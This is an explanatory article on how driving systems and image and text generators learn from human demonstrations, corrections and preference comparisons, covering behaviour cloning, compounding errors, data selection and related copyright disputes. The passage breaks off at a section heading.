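# Teaching AI systems by human demonstration and feedback in driving and creative work

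## How people teach driving systems and creative tools

Teaching by demonstration and feedback means training AI systems with people's examples and judgements instead of written rules. People do this in three main ways: they show the system what to do (demonstrations), step in when it errs (corrections), and say which of several results they prefer (preference comparisons). Developers of self-driving software and of tools that generate images and text use all three, though in very different proportions. Both tasks are hard to capture in written rules, because a good driver cannot list every consideration that goes into merging with heavy traffic, and nobody has a formula for a good picture.

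In 1989 Dean Pomerleau of Carnegie Mellon University published ALVINN, a small neural network that learned to steer a van from example road images, including artificial images of the van off course. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots and Atari-playing programs using people's choices between pairs of short clips, and OpenAI later used similar comparisons to train ChatGPT. In 2024 Tesla replaced its hand-written driving code with a single neural network, a change that *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) treats as a turning point for the whole industry.

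### Basic terms

A policy is the learned rule that turns what a system observes into its next action. The driving model in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) observes images from several cameras and a record of the car's recent motion. Its action is 64 pairs of numbers, one pair for each tenth of a second. One number in each pair sets how hard to accelerate or brake, and the other sets how sharply the path curves. A formula for vehicle motion converts these numbers into a planned path a little over six seconds long.

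For an image generator, the observation is the user's written request (the prompt) and the action is the picture. The generator starts with a random pattern and removes some of the noise in each of many small steps, and engineers can treat every step as a separate action. A text generator writes one word at a time, so the observation is the text so far and the action is the next word.

A reward is a number that measures how good an action or result was. Developers can write part of a driving reward by hand, such as a large penalty for a collision. For pictures, they usually train a reward model to predict the scores people would give.

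Two examples show the terms side by side. In the driving example, a sanitation worker enters the car's path and the car does not give the worker enough room. *Improving While Deployed* (Ren, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) describes this case, using records from production cars in three Chinese cities. The image example is a prompt for an old stone lighthouse on a rocky coast at dawn.

| Term | Driving | Image |
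|---|---|---|
| Observation | Camera views of the worker and the road | The prompt |
| Action | Brake and steer left | The finished picture |
| Policy | The network that turns camera views into a path | The network that turns prompts into pictures |
| Demonstration | A recording of a driver who moves left in good time | A captioned photograph of a lighthouse |
| Correction | The driver takes the wheel as the car passes too close | A person straightens the crooked tower |
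| Preference comparison | A reviewer picks the better of two paths | A rater picks the better of two lighthouses |
| Reward | Credit for progress, a heavy penalty for contact | The score that a reward model predicts |

### What each kind of input tells the learner

A demonstration shows the learner what action to take in a given situation. It does not depend on anything the system did, which is part of the definition in *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025). The learner can copy the action directly, without a reward. But a demonstration does not give the reason for the action or any information about situations the teacher never encountered.

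A correction provides an action and a sign that something was wrong. Metz and colleagues define it as a change that improves a stretch of behaviour. Corrections therefore cover situations the system handles badly, whereas most recorded driving covers situations it already handles. The sign is imprecise, however, because a driver who grabs the wheel does not mark the earlier moment when the plan went wrong, and may have grabbed it late or for no good reason.

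A preference comparison records which image a rater prefers, but not how much better it is, why, or whether either image is good. Raters don't need to know how to make pictures to compare them. A score from 1 to 5 gives more information because it places each image on a scale, and *Qwen-Image-2.0-RL Technical Report* (Xu, Gao and colleagues, 2026) preferred scores for that reason. But scores only help if raters use the scale in the same way.

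These inputs look unlike one another, yet one piece of mathematics covers them. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (2020) treats every human input as a choice from a set of options, made by someone who tends to pick the option with the higher reward. For two options A and B the model is

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{e^{\beta r(A)}}{e^{\beta r(A)} + e^{\beta r(B)}}$$

where $r$ is the total reward of an option and $\beta$ measures how reliably the person picks the better one. With $\beta = 1$, an option that is one point better wins about 73% of the time, and an option three points better about 95%. As $\beta$ grows without limit the person never errs, and each choice becomes a plain inequality, $r(A) \ge r(B)$. The learner's job is then to find a reward that satisfies all the inequalities.

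A comparison contributes one inequality, as does a correction, where the corrected path is A and the original is B. A demonstration contributes many, because the action shown must be at least as good as every alternative the driver had at that moment.

*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) compares how much demonstrations, comparisons, corrections and emergency stops narrow the range of possible rewards. With five inputs of each kind, demonstrations narrowed it most and emergency stops least. With unlimited inputs, comparisons narrowed it most, followed by corrections, demonstrations and stops. Comparisons can rank any two behaviours, including two bad ones, while demonstrations only set the best behaviour against the rest. The analysis also found that even unlimited feedback from a single environment leaves some doubt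 about the reward.

This result concerns how much information each input provides in a small artificial problem, where the reward is a weighted sum of known features. It does not account for the effort of collecting the inputs, and demonstrating emergency braking takes much more effort than clicking. Metz and colleagues tested six kinds of feedback on ten simulated control tasks, three of them highway driving, and no kind worked best on every task. Software generated the feedback in their study too.

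All of this also assumes that people intend their inputs as improvements. *Unified Learning from Demonstrations, Corrections, and Preferences during Physical Human-Robot Interaction* (2022) states this assumption explicitly. It fails when a driver takes the wheel to pull into a petrol station, because the driver isn't trying to correct the system's driving.

### How a driving model learns

An end-to-end driving model uses jointly trained networks, without hand-written rules, to turn sensor readings into a planned path. The model that Ren and colleagues used takes in seven camera views and a laser scan of the surroundings. It produces 32 candidate paths, each six seconds long, and another component ranks them. The car follows the top-ranked path for a tenth of a second, and then the model plans again.

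Training starts with driving logs, which contain camera footage from a fleet of cars and a record of what the human drivers did. The next stage is imitation learning. In its simplest form, behaviour cloning, the network predicts the driver's steering and acceleration from the footage, and the training procedure adjusts the network when its predictions are wrong. Nebot and Berrio Perez credit this stage with the natural feel of such systems, which pick up human habits of lane position, merging and yielding. They also say it is limited because rare events hardly appear in the logs and people respond to them inconsistently.

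The largest models build on networks that have already been trained. Alpamayo-R1 starts from one trained on general images and text, and its own training adds short written explanations that link what is on the road to what the driver did. Its successor, NVIDIA's *Alpamayo 2 Super* (2026), was trained on roughly 115,000 hours of driving video and 3.7 million such explanations.

Once the model is on the road with a supervising driver, the driver's takeovers can provide more training data. In the fleet that Ren and colleagues studied, the car saves the 30 seconds before and the 30 seconds after each takeover, along with the model's own plans, and developers use these records for further training. The Alpamayo-R1 recipe skips this stage and moves directly from imitation to training with rewards.

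The last stage is reinforcement learning, in which the system learns by trial and error to obtain a high reward. It happens mostly in simulation, where a crash harms no one. People still shape the outcome at this stage by deciding what to reward. Nebot and Berrio Perez write that systems are typically rewarded for wider safety margins, smoother changes of speed, and less need for a person to intervene. In Alpamayo-R1, another AI model grades the system's written explanation, and that grade is part of the reward.

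Human driving can become a smaller share of the training data. Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, once relied heavily on recordings of manual driving. Its cars have now driven far more miles without a driver than those recordings cover, according to Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). A second AI system, the Critic, flags poor driving in the driverless miles, and Waymo then generates better alternatives to use as training data.

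### How an image or text generator learns

Image generators are trained in a similar order, but on different material. *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes the full sequence for a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. It begins with a very large collection of captioned photographs, graphic designs, art and some synthetic pictures. Eight filters remove material such as broken files, duplicates, sexual content and images that do not match their captions. The model first learns to make pictures 256 pixels across, then works up to 2,048. Each human-made image serves as a demonstration, although the person who made it probably did not intend it as one.

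Developers then pick a much smaller set of good images and train the model on those, a step known as supervised fine-tuning. According to *Qwen-Image Technical Report* (2025), the images for the earlier Qwen-Image had to be clear, rich in detail, bright and photorealistic. This standard reflects a fairly specific taste, and a developer who wanted moody charcoal drawings would have chosen different images.

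Third, people can teach a system through their preferences. Xu and colleagues asked people to judge images and trained separate reward models for faithfulness to the prompt, beauty, and portraits. The generator then made a group of images for each prompt, and training made the images that scored above the group's average more likely. On a public site where users vote between the outputs of competing models, the trained generator scored 78 rating points higher than the version before this stage. Under the usual Elo formula, that means winning about 61% of direct match-ups.

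Some of these choices are automated. *NextStep-1* (2025), another image generator, produced 16 candidates for each of about 20,000 prompts, and a scoring model separated the better ones from the worse. Qwen-Image-2.0 also feeds user complaints and failed cases back into training through a largely automatic process, in which the only manual step is reviewing and filtering new data.

Text generators are trained in the same way. The model first learns to predict the next word in a large body of human writing. It then learns to imitate answers that people wrote to sample prompts, and finally trains against a reward model built from comparisons of answers. During this last stage, a penalty keeps the model close to its reference model, a copy from before the stage began.

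Unlike the driving sequence, the sequence for image tools has no equivalent of a takeover. A user who dislikes a picture rarely repaints it. They usually type a new prompt or give up, so the developer learns that something was wrong but not what would have been right.

### How the two tasks differ

What a car does now changes the situation it meets a second later, and some outcomes are final. "There is no click reboot or reload or refresh," Waymo's Thirumalai said in Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026). A badly generated lighthouse only wastes a few seconds of the user's time. Unlike a rater, who can take a break, the driver who corrects a car is also its safety system and has to act in time.

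Driving also has hard limits that nearly everyone accepts, such as not hitting people or running red lights. Developers can enforce some of them outside the learned policy. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate onboard layer that checks every proposed path against physical constraints and traffic law, and can block it.

A creative request has no single standard. *Visual Generation in the New Era* (2026) points out that thousands of different images can satisfy one prompt. The survey also warns that long training on chosen examples pulls a generator towards the most common patterns among them. Somebody also has to decide what "better" means. Xu and colleagues required raters to compare outputs using a fixed ranking: match with the prompt first, then structural faults, then texture, then beauty. Another team could reasonably put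 beauty second and end up with a different generator.

Driving and creative work differ in degree. Several of those 32 candidate paths may be good, and how closely to follow the car in front is partly a matter of taste. Pictures can also be plainly wrong, with six fingers on a hand or a misspelt shop sign. But a driving system that met every hard limit would already be close to a good one, while an image generator could avoid every plain error and still produce dull work.

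### Tests, and who is responsible for the driving

Because driving unfolds in steps, the test method matters a great deal. An open-loop test compares the system's plans with a recording without carrying them out. If the plan drifts ten centimetres to the right, the next frame of the recording puts the car back where the human driver had it, and the drift disappears. In a closed-loop test, the system's actions change what it encounters next, so the next view comes from ten centimetres to the right and the error can grow. The other traffic should react as well. Waymo compares open-loop simulation to stepping into a video replay, in which the surrounding cars move but don't react to the system.

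Alpamayo-R1 was tested both against recorded human driving and in closed-loop simulation. On hard cases, its planned paths were up to 12% more accurate, measured by closeness to a recorded human path, than those of a version that plans without written reasoning. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often than that version and had 25% fewer close encounters. Most driving models learn open-loop, by matching recordings, but then have to drive closed-loop. NVIDIA's *Taking Alpamayo to New Heights with Driving Foundation Models and Closed-Loop Training* gives this mismatch as the reason for training in simulation.

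The standard scale of driving automation, from the engineering body SAE International, runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (driverless anywhere). Levels 2 and 4 matter most here. At Level 2, the system steers and controls speed, but a person must watch the road throughout and remains responsible. At Level 4, the system drives within a defined area and set of conditions, with no human fallback. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is Level 2, even though it can handle a whole city trip. Nebot and Berrio Perez use the industry's informal label "L2++" for such products. Waymo's taxis operate at Level 4.

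Experts disagree about whether a driver-assistance system can be improved into a driverless one. Waymo calls this path a "false summit" and argues that a system matures only through miles driven without a human in the car. Waymo is not neutral, since it sells the alternative. Nebot and Berrio Perez are more hopeful about Tesla's camera-only approach, but the evidence they cite is a 2025 pilot in Austin that began with a safety driver in the passenger seat, and their main conclusion is about supervised driving.

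The level of automation also determines who can teach the system. Any owner of a Level 2 car can provide corrections. In a Level 4 taxi, nobody sits ready to take the wheel, so Waymo finds its mistakes through the Critic and feedback from riders and the communities it drives in.

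## Choosing and collecting the examples to copy

A system needs examples to copy before anyone can correct it or compare its outputs. Developers have to decide whose behaviour to record, how much to record, which parts to keep and whose permission to seek. Driving recordings are plentiful but most are uneventful, so the hard part is choosing which to keep. In creative work, the hard part is getting permission, because other people own the best examples.

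### Whose driving to record

In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) used 447,000 hours and 5.6 million miles of driving by Waymo's safety drivers, who sit behind the wheel of its test cars. To maintain quality, they excluded every mile that the software had driven, even in part. The recordings come from cities such as San Francisco and Phoenix and include construction zones, emergency vehicles and many encounters in which drivers and pedestrians had to work out who would go first.

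Tesla collects examples from its customers' cars. During a 2023 demonstration drive, its chief executive, Elon Musk, said that the system trains on video from millions of Teslas and mimics their drivers, InsideEVs reported. The company appears to be selective about which drivers it copies, since Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety file for its expansion into Europe, describes a network that imitates "high quality and safe driving from humans". The file also gives a total of 6.5 billion miles for Full Self-Driving, but the software drove those miles under supervision, so the total doesn't measure how much human driving the software has copied. Some of that supervised driving is also used for training. Former employees described an office in Utah where hundreds of workers tag clips from cars running the software, according to TechSpot.

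Wayve, a London company that supplies driving software to carmakers, says it has tested its system in hundreds of cities without mapping them first, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Wayve Courts Automakers With AI Driving System That Learns Like Humans* (2026). This is evidence that the system can drive in many places, but it doesn't show how much driving went into it. NVIDIA reports that the 80,000 hours of driving behind *Alpamayo-R1* come from more than 1,700 cities in 25 countries.

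### How much driving a system needs

More driving helps, with diminishing returns. Baniodeh and colleagues trained 84 models of different sizes and measured how well each predicted the next moves of the safety driver and of other road users. The prediction error $L$ fell along a curve of the form

$$L(C) = aC^{b} + L_\infty$$

where $C$ is the amount of computing spent on training, $b$ is negative, and $L_\infty$ is a floor that more computing does not lower. To make good use of ten times the computing, a developer should make the model about 4.3 times larger and train it on about 2.8 times as many examples. The best driving model for a given budget was also some 50 times smaller than the best language model, and so saw far more data for its size. The Waymo team suspects that uncommon situations are spread so thinly through ordinary driving that a model needs a great deal of it.

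The floor may reflect real unpredictability in how people drive. It may also come from the set-up, which used overlapping clips and a simplified description of each scene instead of camera images.

Performance in closed-loop simulation improved too. But a model failed a scenario if it caused a collision or made much more or much less progress than the human driver, so a model that safely got through a junction well ahead of the human would have failed. The study therefore shows that scale makes a system drive more like the humans it learned from, but not necessarily better.

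In *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), the gains of an imitation-trained model levelled off much earlier, after about 20,000 recorded scenes, whereas Waymo's set has 59.8 million clips. KE:SAI's *Learning to Drive in a Day* (2026) describes a small camera-only model that was trained on about 1,800 hours of public recordings and outscored Alpamayo 1 (the released version of Alpamayo-R1) in NVIDIA's own simulator. About seven of those hours came from the simulator's training scenes, which may have given the small model an advantage. Even so, NVIDIA had more than forty times as many hours, so hours alone are a poor guide to quality.

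### Which parts to keep

KE:SAI, a research group, thinks NVIDIA probably picked its 80,000 hours from more than a million. NVIDIA then prepared a further set of 700,000 short segments with written explanations. It used simple rules to find clips in which the driver made a clear decision. Some of these decisions were reactions, such as braking for the car in front, and others took preparation, such as waiting for a gap before changing lanes. NVIDIA balanced the number of clips of each kind so that common manoeuvres would not crowd out rare ones.

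People label roughly a tenth of this set by hand, and large AI models label the rest. When a driver reacts to something, the key moment is usually half a second before the driver acts. An annotator first watches only the two seconds leading up to that moment and notes anything that might matter, such as a pedestrian near the kerb. The annotator then watches the next six seconds, discards the clip if the driving was illegal or unsafe, and otherwise writes down what the driver did and why. This order stops annotators from explaining a decision with something the driver couldn't have seen yet. A second annotator checks every human label, and experienced auditors recheck 10% to 20% of them.

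NVIDIA's results show the effect of choosing clips separately from the effect of explaining them. The test measures the average gap between the path the human took and the best of six planned paths. For the larger of two models, further training on the chosen clips without explanations barely changed the gap, from 0.977 to 0.976 metres. Training with the explanations reduced it to 0.908. The smaller model gained a little from the clips alone. This is an open-loop test, but it suggests that picking eventful moments helps little unless the system also gets some account of why the driver acted.

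### Habits that come with the skill

A recording shows what a driver did but not whether it was wise, so an imitation learner copies careful and careless merges alike.

Stop signs are the usual example of how a car that learns from human drivers can pick up their bad habits. Tesla's older Autopilot followed written rules, such as stopping at red lights, according to a passage from Walter Isaacson's biography of Musk quoted in Greenspun (2023). Musk said the newer system has no line of code that makes the car stop at a stop sign. Its behaviour there depends on what drivers in the training clips did, and many drivers creep through. Visconti reported for the news site Teslarati that, according to Isaacson, US safety officials were studying whether to let self-driving cars imitate such habits.

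Tesla's 2022 recall over "rolling stops" involved behaviour that engineers had designed, rather than a habit copied from examples. Tesla's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2022) lists seven conditions that all had to hold before a car could pass an all-way stop at up to 5.6 miles per hour. For instance, the driver had to have enabled the function, and the car had to detect no relevant pedestrians or moving cars nearby. Tesla removed the function from 53,822 cars with a software update. Developers can't switch off a copied habit this way, so they have to remove the examples, add better ones, or penalise the behaviour in later training.

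Developers may also decide to keep examples of human drivers speeding. Tesla has asked European regulators to let its system exceed the detected speed limit when the surrounding traffic does. Tesla reports that, in a sample of 708 European cases where the system was over the limit, it drove no faster than the median car around it in 98% of the high-speed cases. A system that always kept to the limit would follow the law more closely than the drivers it learned from, but it would be slower than the surrounding traffic when that traffic was speeding.

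Some bad habits come from the mix of recordings rather than from any driver. A car's speed usually changes little from one moment to the next, so a network can predict most driving well by holding its current speed and making little use of the camera images. It then brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. KE:SAI addressed it by withholding the car's speed until the network had learned to interpret the scene.

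### Whether people want their own driving style

*Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested whether people want a car to copy their own driving, using 15 students in a driving simulator. Each student drove a 9.6-mile course. In a later session, they rode as passengers while the car drove in four styles: an aggressive one, a defensive one, another student's and, without their being told, their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed out the jerky steering so that nobody would recognise their own drive.

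On average, the students preferred a more defensive driving style than their own. But on each task, 80% to 93% of them chose the style they believed was closest to their own, and about half were wrong about which style that was. Their preferences also depended on the situation. In one lane-changing task, several students had left more room than even the defensive car did, and one complained that the replay of their own driving left too much room.

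Later studies mostly agree that people want a somewhat calmer driver than themselves. In a Florida Atlantic University survey of 352 people, reported in Insurance Journal's *Users Want Self-Driving Vehicles That Drive Like They Do, Sort of* (2021), most wanted a less aggressive version of their own driving, while those who trusted the technology wanted the car to drive as they do. Delmas, Camps and Lemercier (2023), in *Should my automated car drive as I do?*, found the same pattern for speed among 103 people who read short scenarios. In *Exploring the Influence of Driving Context on Lateral Driving Style Preferences* (2024), a simulator study of side-to-side movement, people again failed to recognise their own style and rated it below calmer ones.

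However, Delmas and colleagues review several earlier experiments in which people found a car that matched their style more comfortable and trustworthy. In *Drivers' Evaluation of Different Automated Driving Styles* (Peng, Merat and colleagues, 2022), 24 participants rode in a moving simulator driven by replays of two human drivers and by a network trained on ten drivers. Participants found the replay of a defensive driver the most comfortable, and the network less natural than either human. Imitating several people at once may produce a style that feels unlike any one person's, although this was one small network from several years ago.

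None of these newer studies put people in a self-driving car on a real road, and two of them only asked people to imagine the ride. Even so, the finding that people misjudge their own driving style complicates plans to personalise a car by recording its owner, who may want to be driven differently from how they drive. Basu and colleagues conclude that a car would need other kinds of input to learn what its owner wants, and preference comparisons are an obvious candidate.

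### Training on one author's books

In creative work, the choice of examples can matter even more. For *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) asked 28 writers from leading US creative-writing programmes to write passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. Three AI models (GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro) received the same instructions, with 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and an outline of what should happen.

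For 30 living authors, the team also bought each author's complete works as e-books and cut them into passages of 250 to 650 words. GPT-4o wrote a summary of each passage, and the team fine-tuned a separate copy of GPT-4o for each author to turn the summaries back into the original passages. Each passage therefore served as a demonstration of how that author would write a given scene. The team held back the passages they planned to use in the test.

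The same 28 writers judged the results, along with 516 college-educated readers recruited online. No writer judged their own work. In each comparison, judges saw one human passage and one AI passage without knowing which was which, and chose the one that was better written or closer to the author's style. The table converts the study's odds ratios into the share of comparisons in which judges chose the AI passage.

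| Judges and question | AI with instructions only | AI fine-tuned on the author |
|---|---|---|
| Trained writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| Trained writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, style | 51% | 80% |
| General readers, quality | 57% | 70% |

The trained writers' reversal is striking because general readers already liked the AI's prose. Before fine-tuning, the trained writers marked down passages that a detection program could identify as AI-written, partly because of clichés. After fine-tuning, the detector flagged only 3% of the AI passages, down from 97%. The amount an author had written made no clear difference. Fine-tuning and generating enough raw text for a novel cost a median of $81 per author, not counting the considerable work of turning that text into a book, compared with about $25,000 for one of the trained writers.

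The two columns are an imperfect before-and-after comparison, because the first covers 50 authors and three models, while the second covers 30 authors and one model. General readers agreed with one another only slightly more than chance would predict, and 450 words is long enough to test voice but too short to test plot. Still, the fine-tuned models beat the human writers on quality for 28 of the 30 authors, so a few favourable cases do not explain the result.

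### A small set of chosen pictures

Image generators can also improve a lot from a few well-chosen examples. Dai and colleagues at Meta took a generator trained on 1.1 billion captioned images and trained it further on about 2,000 (*Emu*, 2023). Automatic filters narrowed the candidates, and then people picked the final set, with annotators who understood photography making the last selection. They reported that people preferred the look of the new version's pictures to the old version's 82.9% of the time. Two thousand pictures are too few to teach a model much about the world, but they made this one more reliable at producing attractive pictures, which it could already do occasionally.

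### Consent, payment and copyright

Copyright covers books and pictures but not driving maneuvers such as lane changes. Chakrabarty and colleagues paid for their e-books, while many AI companies took theirs from pirate sites. The judge in *Bartz v. Anthropic* noted that Anthropic had acquired at least five million books from one such site and two million from another.

In the United States, the main legal question is whether training counts as fair use, an exception that allows some copying without permission. One of the four tests for fair use is whether the use harms the market for the original work. The US Copyright Office has warned that AI output could dilute that market even when it copies no sentences. In June 2025, two California judges ruled that training on books was fair use in the cases before them. But one of them, in *Kadrey v. Meta*, accepted the dilution theory and set out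 what authors would need to prove. The preference for fine-tuned imitations is the kind of evidence that judge had in mind. Chakrabarty and colleagues argue that training a model on one author's works to imitate that author should not be fair use.

US copyright law on AI training was still unsettled in late 2026. Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books received final approval in July. In September a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had trained a legal search tool on a rival's case summaries, but the court distinguished that tool from generative AI. This account comes from *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, November 2026). Suits by authors and news publishers against OpenAI and Microsoft were still pending that month, according to the Authors Alliance.

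Writers and artists have mostly asked for consent and payment. In 2023 thousands of authors, including Atwood, signed an Authors Guild letter asking AI companies to get permission and to pay for past and continuing use of their books and for any output that draws on them. In 2024 thousands of musicians, actors, writers and visual artists signed a statement calling for an end to unlicensed training. Chakrabarty and colleagues suggest a compromise in which companies could train general models on copyrighted books if those models refused to imitate individual authors, or if sellers clearly labelled the results as AI-written. The readers in their study judged without labels, so nobody knows yet how much a label would change readers' choices, particularly if the AI book were also much cheaper.

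## Training a system to copy, and why small errors grow

The simplest way for developers to use their examples is behaviour cloning. *Interactive Imitation Learning in Robotics* (Celemin, Pérez-Dattari and colleagues, 2022) defines it as supervised learning on demonstrations that a teacher recorded beforehand. In supervised learning, developers train a network on many inputs paired with the right answers, and it learns to predict the answer from the input.

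### The behaviour cloning objective

Behaviour cloning looks for the policy that disagrees least with the demonstrator, on average, over the situations in the recordings. As a formula:

$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell\big(\pi(s_i), a_i\big)$$

Here $s_i$ is a recorded situation, $a_i$ is the action the driver took in it, and $N$ is the number of such pairs. The loss $\ell$ measures how much the network's prediction disagrees with the driver's action. It can be 1 for a wrong action and 0 for a right one, or the squared distance between the predicted and actual steering angles. Another common choice is the log loss, which is high when the network gives a low probability to the action the driver took.

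Training repeats a cycle. The training program draws a batch of recorded moments, and the network predicts an action for each. The program computes the loss and works out how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect it. The program then shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and draws the next batch. Developers usually stop when the loss on recordings they held back from training no longer falls.

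The formula leaves out what happens after the policy acts. The situations $s_i$ come from human driving, but when the policy drives, its actions affect which situations come next. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2011) defines the real goal as the same average taken over the situations that the policy brings about. Developers can't calculate that average from the recordings, so they have to run the policy to find out which situations it reaches.

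### How small errors grow

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how much small copying errors can matter. Suppose a policy picks the wrong action with average probability $\varepsilon$ in the situations a human driver meets. A drive lasts $T$ steps, and each step gets a penalty between 0 (fine) and 1 (as bad as possible).

The chance of at least one mistake during the drive is at most $\varepsilon T$, because the chances at each step add up to that. Until its first mistake, the policy has done exactly what the human would have done, so it has cost nothing extra. After the mistake it may be somewhere the recordings never covered. In the worst case every remaining step then costs 1, and there are at most $T$ of them. Multiplying the chance by the damage gives

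$$J(\hat{\pi}) \le J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T \times T = J(\pi^*) + \varepsilon T^2$$

where $J$ is the expected cost of a whole drive and $\pi^*$ is the human's policy. If each mistake spoiled only the step on which it happened, the extra cost would be $\varepsilon T$.

Take a car that makes ten decisions a second for one minute, so $T = 600$, and errs once in 10,000 decisions, so $\varepsilon = 0.0001$. If the car undoes every error at once, it can expect $0.0001 \times 600 = 0.06$ bad steps. Now suppose that it stays lost after its first error. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) gives the two parts of the calculation: the first error falls on step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$, and it ruins the $T-t+1$ steps from there to the end. The expected number of bad steps is

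$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}(T-t+1) \approx \frac{\varepsilon T^2}{2} = 18$$

The exact sum is 17.7, nearly 300 times the figure for a car that recovers at once. The general bound of $\varepsilon T^2 = 36$ is about twice as high because it counts the full minute as lost no matter when the error occurs. About 94% of these one-minute drives contain no error, and in the rest the car is lost for half the minute on average. A two-minute drive doubles the expected number of bad steps to 0.12 for the car that recovers, and roughly quadruples it to 69 for the car that doesn't.

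The bound assumes that the human always acts the same way in the same situation. The worked example also assumes that an error is equally likely at every step and, pessimistically, that the car never finds its way back. Real cars often do. Ross and Bagnell's bound is still the best possible without further assumptions, because in some artificial problems the cost does grow with $\varepsilon T^2$.

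Errors grow more slowly when recovery is possible. Ross and colleagues show that if a mistake adds at most $u$ to the total cost when the expert takes over afterwards, the extra cost is at most $u\varepsilon T$. With $u = 5$, the expected number of bad steps for the car in the example is at most 0.3. But $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate in situations the policy itself gets into, and recordings of good driving provide little information about those. Their algorithm, DAgger, therefore has the expert specify what to do in those situations.

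*Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* (Foster, Block and Misra, 2024) proved that plain copying can do better than the older bound suggests, with the gap between learner and expert growing in proportion to $T$ for a given number of demonstrations and no further help from the expert. The proof requires the log loss, one network that handles every step, an expert who acts consistently, and a network capable of representing the expert's rule. Under these conditions, training limits the chance that the learner departs from the expert anywhere in a whole drive, however long the drive is. In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap after adjusting for length.

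Road driving doesn't meet all of these conditions. People respond differently to the same situation, and Foster and colleagues found that when experts are inconsistent, errors can again grow quadratically unless mistakes are recoverable. A network also can't reproduce a decision that depended on something its cameras missed.

### Artificial recoveries

Good drivers stay near the middle of the lane, so recordings of their driving contain few examples of steering back to it. Pomerleau ran into this problem with ALVINN, a network that steered a van. The original version learned from 1,200 simulated road scenes, which took about six hours of computing to produce. A later version learned in about five minutes from a person driving the van at 4 miles per hour, but that person kept to the centre of the road and never had to steer back to it.

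Pomerleau, in *Rapidly Adapting Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*, solved this by altering the camera images. Software shifted and rotated each image to make 14 more, in which the van appeared to be up to 1.25 metres to one side and turned by up to 6 degrees. For each new image, a simple formula gave the steering that would bring the van back to the point the person had been heading for. The network therefore learned these recoveries from geometry, without the person ever demonstrating them.

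The system also stored 200 examples, replacing old images with new ones that had similar steering. Otherwise a long straight stretch would have filled the store, and the network would have lost the ability to take curves. After this training, ALVINN drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, for as much as half a mile at a time.

Almost thirty years later, Waymo researchers found that far more data did not remove the problem. For *ChauffeurNet*, Bansal, Krizhevsky and Ogale (2018) trained a network on 30 million examples, equal to about 60 days of non-stop driving. With pure imitation, the network sometimes hit a car parked on a narrow street, or got stuck behind it, when there was room to edge past.

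The Waymo team took recorded paths and shifted the car at the midpoint by up to half a metre, sideways and lengthways, and turned it by up to 60 degrees. They fitted a smooth curve from there back to the original end point. These examples counted for a tenth as much as real ones, so that the network would learn how to recover from a swerve but not to copy the swerve itself. Some of the altered paths ran into other cars or off the road. The team kept them because the recordings contained no collisions, and these paths let the network learn from added penalties for hitting things.

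ChauffeurNet takes a simplified overhead map as input, so it is easy to move the car within the scene. Camera footage is harder to alter convincingly. *RAP* (2025) instead redraws scenes as simple 3D graphics from new viewpoints, and reports that the images don't need to look like photographs to be useful for training.

Artificial recoveries cover only the mistakes engineers think of. A half-metre drift is easy to simulate because the other traffic can carry on as recorded, but a badly judged merge is harder because it changes how other drivers behave. Bansal and colleagues expected that merging might need reinforcement learning with simulated traffic.

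### Copying the driver for the wrong reasons

A network can match the driver's actions without learning what the driver was responding to. When Pomerleau trained ALVINN on a dirt road with a ditch along its right side, the network learned to steer mainly by the ditch. It drove well in that direction, but on the way back, with the ditch on the left, the van swerved from side to side.

The copycat problem, in which a network mostly continues what the car is already doing, is a similar shortcut. ChauffeurNet's input includes the car's recent positions. In the recordings, a car approaching a stop sign has usually begun to slow down, so a network can predict the stop from the slowing without using the sign. When the network drives, the recent positions come from its own driving. They show no slowing, so the network does not predict a stop and drives past the sign.

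Researchers call it causal confusion when a network treats something that merely accompanies the driver's decision as its cause. Such a network can score well on recordings, where the driver has always started braking at the right time. Bansal and colleagues removed the car's past positions from half the training examples, which forced the network to find other clues in the scene.

*Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) tested an adversarial method for reducing the habit of copying the previous action. One part of the system is trained to recover the previous action from the network's internal signals, while the network is trained to hide it. The method helped a great deal on six simulated control tasks in which the network received exact measurements, but made no significant difference when it received images instead.

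Easy driving encourages these shortcuts. *Is Ego Status All You Need for Open-Loop End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2024) found that the driving in nuScenes, a widely used public dataset, is simple enough that models make too little use of their sensor data. Newer systems have related problems. In a test with 100 paired simulated routes, leading models had memorised how to avoid familiar obstacles and ignored some new ones, according to a summary in KE:SAI's *Talks* of a September 2026 lecture by Andreas Geiger.

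### Following the route marker

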